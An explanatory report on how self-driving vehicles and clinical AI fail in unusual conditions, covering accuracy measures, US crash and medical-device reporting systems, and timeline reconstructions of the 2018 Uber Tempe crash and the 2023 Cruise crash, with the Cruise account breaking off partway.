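# Perception and Prediction Failures of Self-Driving Vehicles and Clinical AI in Unusual Conditions

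## How these systems turn input into a decision, and what makes a condition unusual

Self-driving vehicles and clinical AI systems interpret data about the world and produce an output that a vehicle or clinician acts on. Perception turns sensor or patient data into a description of what is present now, such as a cyclist ahead on the left or a collapsed lung on an X-ray. Prediction estimates what will happen next, such as where the cyclist will be in three seconds or how likely a patient is to develop sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) by tomorrow. Vehicles have a further step, planning, which chooses an action. These steps can also fail in ordinary conditions, but this report covers failures that happened when conditions differed from those the developers had built and tested for, such as low sun, a coned-off lane, a new scanner or a patient with atypical symptoms.

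Three US agencies deal with such failures. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety, investigates possible defects and oversees recalls to correct safety defects. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates selected accidents to find their probable cause and issues recommendations, which it cannot enforce. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including much diagnostic software, before and after they go on sale.

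### One decision on the road

Take a driverless taxi travelling at 25 mph down a city street at dusk. Thirty metres ahead, a pedestrian stands between two parked vans.

Cameras, lidar and radar pick up the scene. Cameras supply colour and fine detail, enough to tell a red light from a green one. Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving car project, fits 29 of them to each of its Jaguar cars. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return. A pulse that comes back after 200 nanoseconds has bounced off something 30 metres away. Millions of these measurements make a three-dimensional picture of the street, by day or night. Radar uses radio waves, measures speed as well as distance, and keeps working in rain, fog and snow.

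Perception software matches lidar measurements to the corresponding camera pixels, a step called sensor fusion, and produces a list of objects. One entry might describe a pedestrian standing still 30 metres ahead, one metre from the lane.

Prediction starts from that list and forecasts where everything that can move will go, typically over the next several seconds, according to *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026). A good forecast for the pedestrian includes several possible paths. It might give a 90% chance that she stays put and a 10% chance that she steps out (the figures are invented, but the form is typical). Planning then compares the paths open to the taxi and picks one, perhaps one that slows to 15 mph and moves half a metre to the left. A control layer turns the chosen path into steering and braking.

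Detecting a pedestrian in time matters as much as labelling her correctly. At 25 mph the taxi covers about 11 metres a second. With half a second of delay and firm braking (4 metres per second squared), it needs about 21 metres to stop. It can stop in time if the perception system detects her at 30 metres. But if she has already stepped out and is detected at 15 metres, the taxi will probably hit her even if prediction and planning work perfectly.

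Planning can also fail by itself, producing the wrong action even when the vehicle's description of the scene includes the hazard. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo described a defect that might cause its vehicles on faster roads to detect a lane that was possibly too flooded to cross and slow down without stopping.

### What end-to-end training changes

For years, engineers built these steps as separate modules, which causes problems where the modules connect. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that engineers may train a perception module to improve a detection score that is only weakly related to good planning, and that the planner may receive a simplified scene that has lost useful detail.

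In response, developers use end-to-end training, which tunes the whole chain at once against the final driving behaviour. When the output is wrong, the training procedure sends an error signal backwards through the network and adjusts each part a little. The earliest end-to-end systems went straight from camera image to steering angle. Most current ones keep some internal structure, but the network learns much of what that structure contains. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports a remark by Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov that "end-to-end" describes a way of training, not an architecture. A system can therefore have modules and still learn end to end.

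Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), for example, describes a system in which one component quickly fuses the sensor data and outputs objects, while a slower model that handles both images and language interprets unusual scenes. Both feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and generates the vehicle's path. Training signals pass through the whole system, but it still represents objects explicitly. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate layer that checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law.

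Tesla and the British company Wayve favour simpler, more unified networks. Waymo argues that pure end-to-end systems cannot meet its safety requirements, though Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) noted that the standards Waymo wants everyone to adopt also favour Waymo, which has the longest head start. Understanding AI suspects that the differences are smaller than either side admits.

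When a system outputs a list of detected objects, an investigator can check whether the pedestrian was on it. This isn't possible with a network that goes from pixels to steering without readable intermediate output. Its log shows only the input and what the car did, so the investigator has to infer a perception failure from the car's behaviour.

Guan and colleagues describe another hazard for systems that learn by imitating expert drivers. When such a system strays from what the expert would have done, it can reach positions that are rare in its training data, where it makes further errors that compound. The car's own last few seconds of driving can therefore turn an ordinary street into an unusual condition.

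### Who is driving, and within what limits

The engineering body SAE sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, and the main legal distinction in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) is between Levels 2 and 3. Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance. A Level 2 system can steer and control speed at the same time, but a human must stay fully engaged. Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving systems, which perform the entire driving task while they are on. At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over on request. At Level 4, which is how Waymo classifies its taxis, nobody in the car needs to be ready to take over.

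A human's role in a driving system depends on the system's design, not on how the human behaves. Under SAE's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), for example, someone who stops watching the road with adaptive cruise control on is still the driver. So when driver assistance misses a stopped car, the investigator has to ask whether the system warned the driver in time, a question that doesn't apply to an empty self-driving taxi because it has no driver. Whether the design relies on a human driver also affects which crashes a company must report under NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*.

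Every automated driving system below Level 5 is designed for a limited set of conditions, called its operational design domain. FAME's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded glossary, lists weather, geography, time of day and road features among the conditions that can define it. These limits can be narrow. Standardland's *ODD* gives the example of a vehicle meant for a single mapped area, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. When a Level 3 system leaves its limits, it may hand the driving to the person. A Level 4 system must be able to reach, without human help, a stable stop that iTeh Standards' *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* calls a minimal risk condition. Either response works only if the system can detect that it has left its limits.

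Companies also change the limits after incidents. On May 18, 2026, seven Waymo vehicles drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company restricted freeway driving the next day and began resuming it on June 25, after a software update.

The medical counterpart is intended use, which covers the patients, equipment and purpose for which a manufacturer offers a device. For instance, if software is intended for frontal chest X-rays of adults, using it on children falls outside its intended use.

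### Three clinical decisions

Among clinical AI systems, image readers most closely resemble a vehicle's perception step. When a breathless man has a chest X-ray in an emergency department, the software receives the image as a grid of brightness values and passes it through a neural network trained on many thousands of labelled X-rays. The network produces a score between 0 and 1 for a collapsed lung. If the score exceeds a preset threshold, say 0.6, the software moves the image to the top of the radiologist's queue. The radiologist still makes the diagnosis. If the software misses a collapsed lung, the diagnosis takes longer, and the absence of a flag may falsely reassure a busy radiologist who has come to expect one.

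A risk score computed from health records does prediction. Every so often it collects what the hospital's computers hold on a patient (age, heart rate, temperature, blood results, drugs ordered) and estimates the chance of sepsis in the coming hours. In one common design, logistic regression, the software multiplies each item by a weight, adds everything up to a total *z*, and converts the total into a probability:

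*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

A total score of −3 gives a risk of about 5%. If a fast pulse and a high white-cell count add 1.5 to the score, the risk rises to about 18%, enough to page a nurse in a hospital that sets its alarm at 15%. Some inputs reflect the staff's judgment as well as the patient's condition. Doctors tend to order a lactate test, a blood test used in severe infection, when they already suspect a problem, so the order alone can raise the score.

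A language model takes text as input. Suppose a doctor types that a 45-year-old woman has had an aching jaw and nausea for two days, and that they get worse when she climbs stairs. The model splits the text into fragments called tokens, computes a probability for each possible next token, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. The answer may list heart disease or a dental problem as the most likely cause. Unlike the risk score, the model doesn't have to produce a separate probability of heart disease that can be checked. If it writes "about 20%", it generates that figure the same way as the rest of the text. The doctor has also done much of the perception already by choosing what to mention, and wording the same facts differently can change the advice.

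In all three cases a clinician, or sometimes the patient, usually takes the step that corresponds to planning. Anyone investigating a clinical failure therefore has to establish both what the software produced and what people did with it.

### Measuring accuracy

Suppose a sepsis score runs on 1,000 patients, of whom 50 develop sepsis, with these results:

| | Developed sepsis | Did not |
|---|---|---|
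| Score raised an alert | 40 | 95 |
| No alert | 10 | 855 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags (40 of 50, or 80%). Specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag (855 of 950, or 90%). Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are true cases (40 of 135, or about 30%). About seven in ten alerts are therefore false, even though sensitivity and specificity both seem fairly high.

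Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the condition is. Suppose the same score is used on a ward where only 10 patients in 1,000 develop sepsis, with the software, sensitivity and specificity unchanged. It finds 8 cases and raises 99 false alarms, so the positive predictive value falls to about 7%.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes. If the score gives 100 patients a 20% risk of sepsis, about 20 should develop it; if 10 do, the score overstates their risk by a factor of two. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case. At an AUROC of 0.90, the case ranks higher in 90% of such pairs, and 0.50 is no better than chance. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every probability would leave it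 unchanged but ruin the calibration. A good AUROC alone is therefore little evidence that a hospital's alarm threshold makes sense.

These measures carry over to driving imperfectly. Sensitivity is straightforward for a pedestrian detector, though vision researchers call it "recall", which in NHTSA documents usually means a vehicle safety recall. Specificity is hard to apply because nobody can count all the places in a street where there was no pedestrian.

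### Four kinds of unusual condition

Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers built a system on and the data it receives in use. Unfamiliar input, or out-of-distribution input, is a single input unlike anything in the training data. Either can occur without the other. The quieter ward above is a distribution shift even if every patient in it resembles hundreds in the training records, because the mix of patients has changed. One bizarre X-ray on an otherwise normal day is unfamiliar input without any general shift.

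"Unusual" covers at least four situations, and they call for different repairs.

Input is degraded when the data are poor, even though the scene may be ordinary. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which despite its name is a driver-assistance system, and which relies on cameras alone. The agency counted nine crashes, one of them fatal, in its inquiry into conditions such as glare and airborne material that obscures the view. In the crashes it reviewed, the system either did not detect that its view had deteriorated or warned the driver only just before impact. One remedy is to add other sensors, and Waymo (2026) relies on lidar and radar when something limits a camera's view. The hospital equivalent of degraded input is an X-ray blurred by the patient's movement.

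In a rare but valid situation, the data are good but the scene is uncommon. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a clear, dry morning in Austin, Texas, when a driverless Waymo car stopped for a school bus with its red lights strobing and stop arms out. The car sent a query to a remote assistant, who advises the vehicle but does not steer it, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past. A robotaxi should be able to handle all the conditions present that morning. In medicine, a sharp, correctly taken X-ray of someone whose heart is on the right side of the chest poses a similar problem.

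Sometimes each case looks ordinary, but the population or the practice around the system has changed. A taxi fleet with experience mostly in warm cities meets different roads and driving when it expands to places with hard winters, as Waymo plans to do with its newest vehicles. In a hospital, one administrative decision can cause the change. If an emergency department starts ordering lactate tests for everyone, an order no longer indicates a doctor's suspicion, and a score trained to treat it as a sign of suspicion will overstate the risk.

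Finally, some conditions appear in no training example. A chest X-ray system built in 2018 could not have been trained on images of Covid-19 pneumonia. Waymo's example of an extremely rare event is a burning vehicle beside clear lanes. A self-driving car would have room to continue, and only knowledge about fire would give it a reason to turn around. Whether a burning vehicle is new to a given system or just rare depends on the system's training data, which outside investigators usually do not have.

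## Collecting failure reports and seeing what they leave out

Investigators often first learn of a failure from a report that a company or hospital had to file. Much of this material is public, and many published statistics on failures of self-driving vehicles and clinical AI come from it. But regulators collect these reports to spot dangerous products early, not to explain why a system failed, and many failures never meet the conditions for a report.

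### Crash reports

The main federal source on crashes is NHTSA's Standing General Order. Since 2021 it has required certain companies to report crashes involving automated driving or Level 2 driver assistance, and the current version took effect on June 16, 2025. The order applies only to companies that NHTSA has served with it, which numbered 106 in May 2026 according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), and it does not require private owners to report.

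A crash qualifies if it happened on a public road in the US and the system was on at some point between 30 seconds before the crash and its end. The 30 seconds allow for a driver who grabs the wheel, or a system that hands back control, just before impact. The deadline depends on the outcome and on the kind of system:

| Outcome of the crash | Level 2 driver assistance | Automated driving system |
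|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, or a vehicle strikes a vulnerable road user | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle needs a tow | No report | 5 days |
| Only property damage, above $1,000 | No report | 15th of the next month |
| Only property damage, $1,000 or less | No report | 15th of the next month, if the vehicle struck something or was the only one involved |

"Vulnerable road user" covers pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists and anyone else who isn't inside a motor vehicle with more than three wheels.

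The time limit for reporting a crash starts when the company receives notice of it. NHTSA defines notice very broadly, so a news story, a customer complaint or a lawsuit is enough, even if the company hasn't verified it. A vehicle can be "involved" in a crash without touching anything, for instance if its sudden braking allegedly made another car crash. Companies that report late or untruthfully risk fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

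These rules produce reports quickly, but without careful checking. Some commenters asked NHTSA to require independent verification, and NHTSA declined, partly because verification would delay information it wants while the evidence is fresh. That seems reasonable for an early-warning system, but it means an entry in the database may rest only on an allegation.

The table also shows why raw counts mislead. Suppose a car using driver assistance hits a guard rail in fog and needs a tow, but the airbags don't deploy and nobody is hurt. The manufacturer doesn't have to report the crash, but if a robotaxi has the same crash, its operator must report it within five days. Comparing the two totals would therefore make the robotaxi look worse. The order also collects no mileage figures, which a fair comparison would need. And a company can report only the crashes it knows about, which was a difficulty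 in NHTSA's inquiry into Tesla crashes in poor visibility because of limits in how Tesla labels its data.

The 2025 amendments removed a one-day reporting deadline for some crashes and ended the requirement to report most crashes in which another vehicle hit the robotaxi and caused minor damage. In May 2026 NHTSA considered 14 public comments and kept the order unchanged. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* called mandatory reporting essential to the agency's work. NHTSA now plans to make the order a permanent regulation. It expects about 9,100 new crash reports a year, roughly 3,700 on driver assistance and 5,400 on automated driving.

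The public can read these reports, but NHTSA lets companies claim confidentiality for three fields: the software version, whether the vehicle was within its operating limits, and the narrative of what happened. Those are the fields an outsider would most want when judging whether unusual conditions played a part. A company has to mark the passages of the narrative that it considers confidential, and NHTSA can reject the claim. Until it does, the public version shows a redaction notice in place of the withheld text. State governments can't see that text either.

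### Investigations, recalls and California's rules

NHTSA combines crash reports with owner complaints, police reports and news coverage to decide what to investigate. Its defects office usually begins with a preliminary evaluation and moves on to an engineering analysis if the problem looks serious. During an investigation, it can demand information that the crash form omits, including mileage and operating limits. It can also look into incidents without a crash.

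A manufacturer that decides its vehicles have a safety defect must send NHTSA a recall report within five working days. Waymo's recall reports on flooded lanes and coned-off freeways are examples. The report must describe the defect and list, in order, the events that led to the decision, so it often explains far more than a crash report. But it is the manufacturer's own account, and it exists only because the manufacturer, sometimes under pressure from NHTSA, concluded that there was a defect.

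California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules, approved on April 28, that add system failures, stuck vehicles, hard braking and miles driven to the data companies must report. The rules also widen collision reporting. Exact duties vary by permit type. According to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), police have been able since July 1 to issue a notice of noncompliance when they see a driverless vehicle break a traffic law, and the company must respond within 72 hours.

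Such a notice could record a failure like the one in Austin, where a Waymo car passed a loading school bus. The car hit nothing, so the federal order didn't require a report. But an officer has to see the violation, and the rules apply only in California. NHTSA wants uniform federal requirements to replace differing state rules, and Covington reports that state and federal politicians have promised to overturn California's.

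### Device reports

The FDA keeps reports about medical devices in a database called Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience, or MAUDE. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to. They must also report a malfunction if a repeat would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone. They normally have 30 days, or five working days if the problem needs action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. Hospitals have ten working days to report a death or serious injury, but they don't have to report malfunctions. Doctors and patients can report if they wish.

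These duties apply only to software that legally counts as a medical device. This may exclude general-purpose chatbots that doctors consult and some of the risk scores that hospitals use.

Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, tested how much can be learned about AI from MAUDE. They linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. The FDA had cleared all the devices through its 510(k) route, which requires a manufacturer to show that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

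Of the 943 reports, 319 concern a laboratory machine that identifies microbes and 275 concern a home blood glucose monitor, together 63% of the total. Many of the glucose reports describe user errors, such as using an expired test strip, which are very different from an image-reading program failing on images from a new scanner. The 943 reports therefore shouldn't be treated as 943 failures of AI. The number of reports is also a poor basis for ranking products, since a diligent manufacturer files more. A remote monitoring platform had only two reports, but both described emergency alerts that failed to reach the intended staff.

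The 943 reports often omit basic facts. None gives the location of the event, 32% lack its date, and 30% lack the reporter's occupation. Among reports on medical devices in general, about 22% lack the date and 13% lack the occupation. Without a date or place, an investigator can't check whether a hospital had just changed its scanner or software, or started seeing different kinds of patients.

The categories can also mislead. Reporters classed 857 events as malfunctions, 84 as injuries and two as deaths. Both deaths were of glucose monitor users, but Babic and colleagues found that one report describes the death as unrelated and the other gives no indication that the device was involved. In another case, a patient received a negative result from a heart analysis in January 2019 and then developed serious chest pain. A later scan showed that the result had been wrong. The company reported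 an injury but later traced the error to a human analyst, not the software.

More fundamentally, some failures can't appear in a report about one patient. If software estimates an 80% chance that a man has a disease and he turns out not to have it, the estimate isn't necessarily wrong. Poor calibration shows only across many patients, so no hospital would file a report about it. The same is true of many distribution shifts, which make a system somewhat worse across thousands of patients without causing one dramatic mistake. Babic and colleagues acknowledge that MAUDE was never meant to catch such problems.

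Handley, Krevat and colleagues found in *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) that many such reports lacked enough detail to implicate the AI.

### Recalls and the evidence before clearance

A medical recall is a correction or removal of a product that the FDA considers to violate the laws it enforces. Manufacturers start nearly all recalls voluntarily, and most corrected products stay in use. Recalls are better evidence than MAUDE reports that something was wrong with a device, because the manufacturer has acted on the problem, but they are much weaker evidence about what went wrong.

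In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. They found 182 recall events involving 60 devices (6.3%). Each event pairs one recall number with one device, so a single fault that affects five devices can count five times. Manufacturers attributed 109 events to diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the events came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general.

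The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for the type of company, clearance year and specialty. This is consistent with untested devices failing more often but doesn't prove it, because devices that skip clinical testing may differ in other ways. Lee and colleagues also had to leave out software updates that manufacturers didn't label as recalls, and such updates may be the most common repair for AI products.

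*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices from FDA authorization until recall or August 2024. The study combined FDA data with safety notices from 18 European countries and used a Bayesian model to estimate how more than 30 factors affected the time to recall. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the devices (4.8%), half of them within about 15 months of authorization.

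Before adjustment, manufacturers had recalled 2.6% of devices with a clinical performance study and 7.2% of devices whose public records didn't show whether there had been one, a nearly threefold difference. After adjustment, the estimated difference shrank to a factor of 1.39, partly because the model pulls weak effects towards zero. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with no difference. The clearest difference was between software combined with a physical device (12.1% recalled) and standalone software (2.1%), so many "AI device" recalls may have little to do with AI.

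Ren and colleagues don't dwell on a more worrying result in the same data. Of the 43 recalled devices, 22 had no matching entry in either MAUDE or the European notices. Some matches may have been missed because product names differed. Still, a search of the incident databases would have found nothing for about half of the devices with a problem serious enough for a recall.

Recall records also often leave the cause unclear. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) sorted 162 recalls of AI devices by recorded cause. The most common, at 42%, was "software design", which could mean anything from a scrambled display to a model that fails on children. Manufacturers were still investigating another 23%, compared with 9% of recalls of 510(k) devices in general. The manufacturer usually analyzes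 the cause, and the FDA checks whether its reasoning makes sense.

Failure reports would be easier to interpret if we knew how often each device was expected to fail, but there is little evidence from before clearance. Lunde (2026) searched for trials and publications on all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared or approved by December 5, 2025. Only 34 were linked to registered prospective trials, which enrol patients first and then observe what happens. Three had been tested for effects on outcomes that matter to patients, such as deaths or readmissions. Ren and colleagues counted 505 devices with clinical performance studies, but such studies can use stored data. So if a hospital reports that a device missed a tumour, there may be no good estimate of how many tumours it should be expected to miss.

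### Failures that leave no record

Near misses are the largest gap in failure reports for vehicles. If a robotaxi fails to detect a cyclist who swerves out of the way, there is no impact and so no federal report. In 2026, NHTSA refused to add near misses because of the burden on companies, and argued that even reports of minor collisions are less likely to lead to useful action. This may be right for an agency that has to choose which defects to pursue, but leaving out near misses is a serious loss for research on rare conditions, since a perception failure in low sun is the same failure whether or not the cyclist avoids the collision. California's data on hard braking will capture some near misses, but not those in which the vehicle never detected a reason to brake.

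In hospitals, the equivalent is a wrong output that a clinician corrects. If a radiologist spots a collapsed lung that the software missed and treats the patient, the patient is unharmed and the hospital has no duty to report a malfunction. Babic and colleagues describe another case, in which doctors find a triage tool so unhelpful that they ignore it. The doctors probably won't tell the manufacturer, and the manufacturer won't tell the FDA.

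Missed diagnoses that nobody connects to software are even harder to find. When a sepsis score stays low for a patient who is developing sepsis, the system raises no alarm, pages no one, and adds no note to the record. If she gets worse overnight, her doctors will ask what they overlooked, but they may never check the previous evening's score.

Suppose software misses 100 collapsed lungs in a year and radiologists catch 90 of them. Of the other ten patients, seven are diagnosed late and recover, and three suffer serious harm. Someone checks the software's output for the X-ray in only one of those three cases, so the FDA receives one report for the 100 failures. That report is also unrepresentative, because it reached the FDA only after a radiologist missed the collapsed lung too, the patient was seriously harmed, and someone checked the software's output.

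ECRI, a US patient-safety nonprofit, is trying to collect some of the missing information. In August 2026, it expanded its existing network for reporting device problems to include AI errors (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). By November it had begun to receive reports, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, also said that the FDA had given ECRI a contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in real use. He said ECRI was looking for hospitals to take part, but gave no timetable.

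The two projects address different gaps. A reporting network can collect errors, including some that harmed nobody, but only if clinicians notice and report them. Measuring a device's performance across many patients could reveal poor calibration or a gradual decline that no individual would see.

### Can a report support a causal claim?

A report can justify an investigation without being good evidence of cause. The following questions help to judge whether a report is also good evidence of cause. For instance, a report that doesn't establish what the system produced can't by itself show that the system caused the harm.

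1. Was the system on, and which system was it? A crash report may concern a system that shut off 20 seconds before impact. Under earlier versions of the order, companies also sometimes labelled driver assistance as automated driving and vice versa, as NHTSA acknowledges.
2. How does the reporter know? An engineer who has read the vehicle's log is a better source than a company passing on a claim from a lawsuit.
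3. What were the conditions? Blaming glare requires at least the time, the place and the direction of travel. Blaming a new scanner requires the date of the scan and the date of the installation.
4. What did the system produce, and when? For a vehicle, this means what it detected and how it responded. For a clinical system, it means the actual score, flag or text, not somebody's recollection that "the AI missed it".
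5. What did people do with the output? An account of the Austin case that left out the remote assistant's wrong answer would have put the whole failure on the software.
6. Has anyone ruled out other explanations? The expired test strip and the analyst's mistake both first looked like device failures.
7. Would a correct output have changed the result? If a patient was already receiving antibiotics when the sepsis alert should have sounded, the missing alert probably did no harm.
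8. Does the claim concern one event or a pattern? One wrong prediction says little about a system that deals in probabilities. A claim that the system does worse in fog or on children needs a set of cases, including ones in which it worked.
9. Has anyone outside the company checked the explanation, and is this the latest version? NHTSA expects companies to revise about 9% of their five-day reports on driver assistance and 4% of those on automated driving. The first version may name a cause that the company has since abandoned.

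## Reconstructing a crash from the vehicle's own records

A failure report can show that something went wrong, but investigators usually need the vehicle's own data to explain why. Test vehicles and robotaxis typically record their sensor measurements, the objects the software listed, the paths it predicted for those objects, and the commands it sent to the brakes and steering. Investigators put these records on one timeline with video and physical evidence. For each moment before the crash, they then ask what was there, how the software represented it, and what the vehicle or a person could still have done.

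### Building the timeline

The first task is to save the data and the exact software version, since updated software may process the same sensor data differently. There may be little data to save. NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* includes a finding that no rule requires driving automation to record anything about its operation, so investigators depend on what the developer chose to keep.

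Next, investigators have to align the clocks. Cameras, lidar and braking computers may each keep their own time, and at 40 mph an error of 0.2 seconds misplaces the car by about 12 feet. Investigators can align the records using an event that appears in several of them. First contact with a pedestrian, for example, may show up both on video and as a jolt in the motion data. Investigators set this moment to zero and time other events from it.

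Investigators also need an account of the scene that doesn't rely on the software's object list, because they are testing that list. Video, raw lidar measurements, damage, marks on the road and a survey of the site can all contribute. Perception failed if the list omits or misplaces someone who was there, while prediction failed if the list is right but the software expected that person to take a different path.

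Whether there was still time to stop is a matter of arithmetic. A car travelling at speed *v*, with a delay *t* before the brakes act and a deceleration *a*, needs a distance of

*d* = *vt* + *v*² / (2*a*)

Comparing *d* with the distance to the pedestrian at each moment gives the last point at which braking would have prevented the crash.

### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was a Volvo SUV with Uber's experimental driving system, and a safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The road was dry and lit but had no crosswalk where the woman crossed. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the fullest account.

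Much of the evidence came from Uber, which supplied a summary of the data and, on request, a playback of the sensor and vehicle data, according to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*. Investigators used this material to build their timeline. The group that examined the automation consisted of one NTSB investigator, an Uber manager and a Volvo director. Investigators could check the car's speed and movement against Volvo's factory-fitted recorders, whose data matched Uber's, but they had no independent check on how Uber's software had labelled the pedestrian.

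The software first detected her when the car was doing 44 mph:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Radar detects her about 350 feet ahead, where the left-turn lanes begin |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | Lidar detects her as a new object |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | The label changes |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | She has just entered that lane, about 243 feet ahead |
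| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle or other | Stationary or along the next lane | The label changes several times |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | The label changes |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | The label holds |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path | The software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Steering around her is no longer possible, and a one-second pause in braking begins |
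| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | The pause ends, an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | None recorded | None recorded | The safety driver takes the wheel |

The car hit her at 39 mph.

The sensors detected the pedestrian early enough, but Uber's software kept changing her label, which led to wrong predictions. The software estimated an object's path from its label and previous positions, but discarded those positions whenever the label changed. With only one position to go on, it couldn't calculate that she was moving, so it treated her as stationary. If the label then held for a moment, the software assumed she would move as that kind of object usually does, and vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane normally travel along it. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, it therefore switched between two wrong predictions, neither of which put her in front of the car.

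Even a correct label might not have been enough, because the software did not assign pedestrians away from crosswalks the goal of crossing the road. It could predict a crossing from a person's measured movement, but only if it kept labelling that person as a pedestrian, and it never gave this woman that label. The NTSB considered mid-block crossings a risk that Uber should have anticipated. Uber's test fleet had covered the route about 50,000 times, and its safety drivers had trained for jaywalkers and met them on the road.

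Uber added the pause in braking deliberately because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. When a situation called for very hard braking, the software waited one second so that it could check the hazard or the safety driver could take over. It didn't alert the driver when the pause began. If the software then calculated that the hardest braking it was allowed to use couldn't prevent the collision, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking hard to reduce the force of the impact.

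Removing the pause alone would probably have helped only a little. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 73 feet from the woman, and stopping at Uber's braking limit of 7 metres per second squared would have taken at least 87 feet. Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up. A rough calculation from the logged speeds suggests that the car would have hit her at 30 to 35 mph even if the software had started braking at once. Uber later removed the pause and let braking build up to four times as fast, which together would have cut the impact speed to a little over 20 mph. To avoid her, the software would have needed a better prediction a second or two earlier.

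The safety driver was meant to compensate for such weaknesses. A camera facing her showed that she looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, including from six seconds until about one second before impact. She told investigators she had been using Uber's tablet, but its log showed no interaction in the last 19 minutes, and a streaming company's records showed her account was playing a television show.

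An attentive driver could probably have seen the pedestrian in time. Four days after the crash, police drove the same car slowly towards an officer in dark clothes with a bicycle, under the same lighting, and the driver could see the officer from 637 feet away. Investigators also found that nothing had blocked the view. In the dashboard video, the pedestrian becomes visible only about two seconds before impact, but cameras can make a night scene look much darker than it does to the eye.

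The NTSB estimated that a driver who started braking as hard as possible within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve before the crash site would have stopped in time. The estimate is cautious because it allows 2.1 seconds for braking, and a braking car covers only about half the distance it would cover at a steady speed in the same time.

### San Francisco, October 2023

On October 2, 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in a San Francisco crosswalk and threw her in front of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, then a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then drove about 20 feet with her underneath. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to analyze the crash and published a redacted version of Exponent's review, along with a law firm's report on what Cruise had told regulators (Cruise, 2024).

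Exponent studied nine camera views aligned in time, stepped through the recorded perception, prediction and planning data frame by frame, and inspected the car. However, it relied on data from Cruise and couldn't guarantee that the data were complete. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, merged the timelines in the two reports and advised readers to assume that both present Cruise as favourably as possible.

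The taxi's perception system worked well at first, detecting the pedestrian 38 seconds before the taxi hit her and labelling her correctly. She stepped into the crosswalk against the signal 7.9 seconds before contact. The software correctly predicted that she would clear the taxi's lane in time, and the taxi accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was crossing that lane. Koopman argues that accelerating may have broken California traffic law and that it left less time to react to surprises.

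She then stopped in the next lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her. The software's predicted paths for her and the Nissan were now consistent with a collision, but the software only checked whether either of them would get in the taxi's way, not what would happen if they hit each other. The Nissan struck her at about 22 mph, 2.9 seconds before the taxi did.

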